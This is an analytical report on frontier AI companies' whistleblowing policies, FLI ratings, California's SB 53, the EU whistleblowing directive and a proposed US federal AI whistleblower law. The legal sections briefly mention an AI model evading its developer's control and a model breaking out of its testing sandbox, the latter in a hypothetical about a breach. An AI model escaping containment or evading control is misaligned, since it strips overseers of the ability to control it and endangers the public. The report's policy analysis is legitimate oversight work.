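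Staff received the new version in February, but Anthropic did not post it publicly until 24 March, so the public version was out of date for more than three weeks. The delay was small, but it shows that companies need to keep their published policies current.

### AIWI's first assessment

AIWI published its first thoughts in December 2025 and, as far as its published work shows, has not updated them since the revision. It was mostly pleased, and said Anthropic was the first company to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is fair as a comparison with OpenAI but perhaps a little generous, since SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later and Anthropic published its framework for complying with that law the same month.

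AIWI also called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system. Anthropic said it would check compliance with the policy through ongoing monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI found this promising but had no details of what Anthropic would measure or how.

The commitment falls short of Level 2 transparency, which requires a company to publish the results. Anthropic could count reports, survey whistleblowers and hire an outside reviewer without telling the public anything. It had already shared some information about the system's use informally, during a review of the RSP with METR. AIWI wanted it to do so regularly, and said that publishing figures on use and outcomes would make Anthropic the first AI company to reach Level 2.

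Anthropic's claim to Level 1 is also open to question, because AIWI defines that level as publishing the full policy and calls Anthropic's published policy partial. AIWI nevertheless stopped counting Anthropic among the companies that do not publish. Its first question for Anthropic was how the RSP policy relates to the unpublished ones, which it found "a bit confusing". An employee deciding where to take a concern could be confused too.

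### The missing test at Anthropic

Suppose the contracted tester from the OpenAI example works at Anthropic instead and believes the company released a model without a test its safety framework requires.

If the RSP requires the test, the policy is meant for this case, and the tester can report directly to Anthropic without working out whether a footnote refers them back to the staffing firm. If only the Frontier Compliance Framework requires the test, the tester may be using the wrong channel and cannot look up the right one because Anthropic has not published its other policies.

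The report then reaches the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the question is whether Anthropic complied with the RSP. This should suit the tester much better than OpenAI's review of safety concerns, which could end with a finding that senior managers knew about the missing test. At Anthropic, it should not matter who knew, because compliance depends on whether the RSP required the test. But the officer may have known too, so a cautious tester would choose another recipient and would have to guess who had not been involved.

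If the assignment then ends, a tester at Anthropic might have to argue that the company's promises applied to them at all, whereas OpenAI's policy expressly covers contractors. So the tester would probably get a more relevant investigation at Anthropic but a clearer promise of protection at OpenAI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council that AI companies "run on a startup mindset" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely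 than not that humanity loses control’*).

Coxon's testimony shows how much Anthropic's published policy leaves out. The policy would not cover a worry that the whole industry is moving too fast, because that is not an allegation that Anthropic broke its own rules. It would cover careless checking of code only if the RSP required better checking. OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern is broad enough to cover both complaints, whereas at Anthropic the most likely place for them is the general forum. The testimony is not evidence that Anthropic's channels failed, since Izaguirre's account does not mention a report through the hotline, a specific breach of the RSP or any retaliation.

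Days after Coxon went public, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said AI development needed to slow down. He may not have caused this, but an internal report about RSP compliance could hardly have drawn such a response.

### FLI's scores

FLI graded eight companies on its whistleblowing rubric in winter 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. It did not grade Mistral. The scores run from 0 to 10, and each group of criteria counts for a fifth of the overall average.

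| Company | Channels, access and coverage | Protection | Investigation | Governance | AI safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

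Anthropic received the highest score although it had not published a full policy. This was possible because FLI's rubric, which AIWI recommends, gives little weight to publication, AIWI's minimum demand. Anthropic scored 0 for how easily people could find its policy, but a 10 would have raised its overall average only from 4.7 to 5.0.

All eight companies scored zero on eight of the 29 items, including a right of appeal, acknowledgement within seven days, a year of monitoring for retaliation, staff training and outside certification. Some of these zeros may reflect a lack of evidence, since one of AIWI's informants mentioned whistleblowing training at their company.

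Anthropic's scores show how hard it is to grade a policy that outsiders can't read. FLI gave Anthropic 10 for the range of people its policy protects, but the text Anthropic later published is worded for employees. FLI also gave it 0 on whether it had a channel run by an outside provider, but the published text names one, NAVEX. Anthropic's other policies might explain the first mismatch, and it may have hired NAVEX after FLI's assessment. Without the documents, readers can't tell whether FLI or Anthropic made a mistake.

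### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

In December 2025 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies or nothing at all. It is unclear whether any of the four has since published a full policy.

Google DeepMind told FLI that it does have a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to Google's code of conduct. It added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. FLI gave Google 2 out of 10 for accessibility, so it evidently didn't think the code was enough.

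Google DeepMind told FLI that its internal policies let staff report breaches of its safety framework, safety concerns that involve no rule violation, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. It also said it protects people who go to outside parties when internal channels fail. As described, this coverage is broader than what OpenAI reported in the same survey, since OpenAI did not claim to cover misleading statements. If the answers are accurate, Google has little to fear from publishing the policies.

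Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena at the same hearing as Coxon. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them, Stan reported. Like the OpenAI employees who emailed executives, Turner took his concern directly to a company leader, so his account provides little information about Google's formal channels.

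Meta discloses more than its place on AIWI's list suggests. FLI gave it 8 for accessibility, and 10 each for anonymous two-way reporting and a channel run by an outside provider. But it scored zero on every item about AI safety. Meta seems to have an ordinary corporate hotline that people can find, but no stated protection for someone who reports a safety problem such as a suppressed evaluation.

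It also scored zero on exempting safety disclosures from confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Meta has enforced such terms. After its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams published a critical memoir, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book, according to Transformer. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

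xAI is the only one of the four to have given a reason for secrecy. In FLI's survey of summer 2025, it explained that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason. OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it did not give anybody else the right to use it.

xAI's answers also changed between the two surveys:

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
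|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Not provided for | Allowed, with no technical measures specified |
| Starting an investigation | Needs management approval | Needs no approval, even for cases about senior managers |
| Concerns covered | Violations of law, safety concerns that break no specific policy, pressure to compromise on safety, misleading statements | Violations of law |

xAI may have rewritten its policy in those months, or different people may have filled in the forms. The first two changes are improvements and the third is a large step back. An xAI employee who relied on the summer answers to report an unsafe but legal release could have been unprotected by winter. By October 2026 the company was operating as SpaceXAI, and it stayed away from the New York hearing despite a subpoena, as Stan reported.

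The least is known about Mistral, a French developer that appears in neither of FLI's surveys. When AIWI launched its campaign, Mistral was at Level 0, the lowest of AIWI's three levels of disclosure.

Companies may also stay silent for reasons they prefer not to state. Transformer suggests that executives fear giving staff licence to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A carefully written public policy could address that fear by specifying exactly which disclosures the company does not protect.

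After AIWI launched its campaign and asked one company's employees whether they supported the campaign, the company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch and remained comfortable with its own legal position. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was one of the four.

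## The law, and whether reporting internally is safe

A company can rewrite its whistleblowing policy whenever it likes, and staff may be unable to enforce any version of it. Laws are harder to change and easier to enforce. California and the European Union already require some AI companies to run internal reporting channels and forbid them from punishing certain people who report. As of August 2026, Congress had considered similar protection for AI workers nationwide but had not enacted it.

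### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must set up an internal channel. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law research organisation LawAI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026, although Anthropic had also published a framework for complying with the law. The analysis is not independent of AIWI, because Abra Ganz, who co-writes AIWI's legal guidance, lists it among her work.

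The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Certain employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Each month, the company must tell the whistleblower how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. AIWI noted in its review that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise the monthly or quarterly updates.

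The law does not define "reasonable", and LawAI notes that a company might put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or even an executive whom employees might need to report. The law also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, which is easier if only a few employees may use the channel.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risk. An older section of California's labour code protects them for reporting illegal conduct, which now includes violations of SB 53.

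| | Report of a catastrophic risk | Report of a violation of law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What they need reasonable cause to believe | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | Somebody has broken a law or regulation, including SB 53 |
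| Whom they can tell | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, an employee who can investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry |

The law sets a demanding threshold for catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Even a large cyberattack does not count if a human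 directs it. LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because hardly anyone can calculate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant danger to even one person.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include everyone with some responsibility for information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide.

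These definitions matter less to an employee who discovers that the company skipped a safety test. If the company's published framework under SB 53 requires the test, skipping it violates the law, and any employee in California can report it without having to estimate casualties. The contracted tester in the earlier examples is worse off, because California's whistleblower law covers only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

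An employee who sues over retaliation under SB 53 must first show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Terracol recommends much the same rule, which can decide a case when both sides have a plausible story. For instance, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to a product launch, and that the company attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

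SB 53 also lets courts order temporary relief and award lawyers' fees to employees who win. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so a lawsuit is a bigger risk for large companies.

SB 53 lets people use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

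### The late amendments and the trade-secret objection

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill, legislators replaced dozens of lines and narrowed the protection, the San Francisco Public Press reported. An expert panel commissioned by the governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported the early drafts, criticised the narrower version. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said he could not recall the details of the changes, and his office would not name the people involved. Sophie Luskin, whom AIWI has cited as a whistleblowing expert, also criticised the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), but credited it with requiring a secure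 channel and protecting internal reports.

Any employee can report a violation of law before anybody gets hurt, and a covered employee who warns of a catastrophe needs reasonable cause but doesn't have to be proved right. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it describes the law as protecting employees only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. The confusion may come from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which mostly does require harm. That definition helps determine which employees the law covers and what companies must report to the state, but it does not limit what employees may report.

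AI companies wanted narrower protection because they feared insiders would reveal proprietary information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and also signed AIWI's call, said the companies had asked Wiener's team to consider that harm. Gandhi partly agreed with them, arguing that the more people the law protects, the more might use it unfairly.

This objection has some merit, since it is hard to report a dangerous model without describing how it works. But SB 53 protects reports to superiors, certain colleagues and the authorities, and does not explicitly protect disclosures to journalists or competitors. Extending it to contractors would have let more people take secrets to the Attorney General, but not publish them. Strict rules on how the authorities store and share reports would address the companies' fear more directly than leaving contractors unprotected.

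### The EU Whistleblowing Directive

The EU's 2019 directive covers far more people. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. In limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who disclose their concerns publicly. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months.

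But the directive only covers breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and data protection. The EU's later AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to the list. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a January 2026 guide for AI company staff, people with contracts under EU law were due to get enforceable protection for reports of AI Act breaches in August 2026. The directive still doesn't cover dangers that break no EU rule, and it doesn't protect an employee in San Francisco on a Californian contract.

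When a company does not publish its policy, outsiders cannot check whether it meets the directive's deadlines or covers everyone the directive requires, so any suspicion of a breach remains unproven.

The EU has also come close to adopting AIWI's minimum demand. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta has not signed the code. Kodama and Chen quote a commitment in the code to tell workers about the whistleblower policy every year and make it readily available, "such as by publishing it on their website". Publication is only an example, so a company could probably meet the commitment by posting the policy on its internal network.

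### The proposed federal law

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

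Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages in federal court. The National Whistleblower Center says companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights or force disputes into arbitration. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups supporting the bill, which was addressed to the chair of the committee responsible for it.

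The bill's most important feature is that it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger breaks no law, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

They apply the test to the Hugging Face breach. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model could break out of its testing environment, and had told a government body. For SB 53 to protect this as a report of catastrophic risk, the employee would have needed a job the law covers and reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, the employee would only have had to show a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific. A warning that a certain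 model can get through a certain gap in its sandbox would probably count as specific, but a general complaint that the company monitors its models badly might not.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment also covers contractors. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether the Senate has adopted the amendment.

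### What AIWI would add

In July 2026 AIWI and CARMA published *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators. It recommends keeping SB 53's monthly and quarterly updates and making the internal channel confidential and independent of both executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. Ideally, staff could also use the channel to report directly to the board. This is AIWI's most compact published list of what it wants from an internal channel, though it isn't addressed to companies.

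Several of their other proposals respond to conditions in the AI industry:

- **Equity.** Courts should be able to restore lost equity explicitly. Self-reported data put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity.
- **Visas.** Foreign employees can lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. Ganz and Koch would give them temporary permission to remain if there is reasonable cause to believe their report.
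- **Outside evaluators.** Protection should extend to organisations that assess critical risks and to their staff.
- **Routine safety work.** Employers should not be able to argue that a tester who reported a danger was merely doing the job and so was not a whistleblower.

California law already protects employees who report illegal conduct as part of their job. But neither the law nor the guide lists a private evaluator such as METR among the recipients of a protected report. So the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would probably get little help from either for what they told METR, even if telling METR was part of their work.

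Ganz and Koch also want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes a whistleblower within 90 days of a report. This would help with the subtle reprisals that AIWI's informants expect, but an employee who expected a justified dismissal could file a report first to make the dismissal harder. For proven retaliation, they propose fines in proportion to revenue and criminal penalties for the managers responsible.

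The guide is inconsistent on whether the law should protect public disclosure. In the PDF, Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting it, because such protection would be unprecedented in the US. On the web page, they say an excellent bill would protect it, at least when there is imminent danger to public health and safety.

### Are internal reporters more likely to face retaliation?

AIWI campaigns for better internal channels but warns insiders that using them may increase their risk. In its review of OpenAI's policy, AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that whistleblowers had reported internally in over 90% of the retaliation cases they brought against companies under federal law.

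This does not by itself show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, 900 of them to their employer and 100 only to an authority, and employers retaliate against one in ten people in each group. Internal reporters would then make up 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both groups faced the same risk.

Comparing the risks requires knowing what share of all whistleblowers report internally. The closest figure on AIWI's campaign page comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays awards for useful tips. According to its 2021 report, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation. If that share held for all whistleblowers, the 90% figure would mean that those who reported internally were three times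 as likely as the rest to become a retaliation case. But the SEC's figure leaves out everyone who reported only to their employer, because the SEC pays only people who report to it. The true share is probably higher, which would reduce or eliminate the difference in risk.

There is still good reason to expect some difference, because a company cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about, and a report to an authority may stay secret longer than one to a manager.

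The law can also favour reporting outside the company. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protect people only if they report to the SEC. The ruling applies only to that act, and California law protects reports to a superior. The federal AI bill would protect internal reports too. An OpenAI employee in California who reports a breach of the company's framework therefore has less legal reason to report externally first than someone who reports securities fraud and wants Dodd-Frank's protection.

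AIWI reports that the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles reports. The Center still signed AIWI's call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. These positions are compatible because staff need to see a policy to learn whether the legal department runs the channel.

### Do internal channels work?

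The largest study that AIWI cites, from George Washington University in 2020, covered nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. It found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. AIWI uses this as evidence that good reporting systems benefit companies.

The study is large, but it shows only a correlation. A well-run company might receive more reports because its staff trust it, and face fewer lawsuits because it behaves better, without the reports reducing the lawsuits. Fewer fines could mean that companies fixed their problems or that they hid them from regulators. Fines and lawsuits are also poor evidence of what happened to the people who reported.

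EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. EQS has an obvious interest in this result, and companies could not count damage from fraud that nobody discovered.

Both sources concern ordinary corporate misconduct. Fraud usually leaves records that an investigator can check, but a dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release may depend on technical judgement.

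There is little evidence from AI companies themselves. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders, including contractors, but its campaign page does not give the number of interviews. It found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and that staff suspect raising a concern would be ineffective, or even a trap that could make their working lives harder. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be more suspicious than their colleagues, but a company with a trusted system could easily counter this evidence by publishing a staff survey.

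### AIWI's advice to insiders

AIWI's case for better channels holds even if internal reporting is not the safest choice. Many people will tell their employer first whatever anyone advises, so making that less dangerous is worthwhile. AIWI recommends that individuals see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, and Kodama and Chen also suggest getting legal advice before using internal channels.

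AIWI also lists questions to consider before reporting internally, including whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem. If a team has hidden a failed test from executives, an internal report may be enough to fix the problem. If the executives knew about the failure when they approved the release, they learn only that somebody objects. AIWI tells insiders to find out how the company treated earlier critics, who controls the reporting channel, and whether their contracts let the company take back equity.

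Seeing a lawyer takes time, which an employee may not have if the release is next week. Few people would call a lawyer before raising an everyday concern with a manager, such as a test result that looks wrong. Yet that conversation may be the employee's first report, and a later retaliation case could depend on whether there is a record of it. This is one reason to get advice early, and AIWI's Contact Hub helps insiders find lawyers who work for free.
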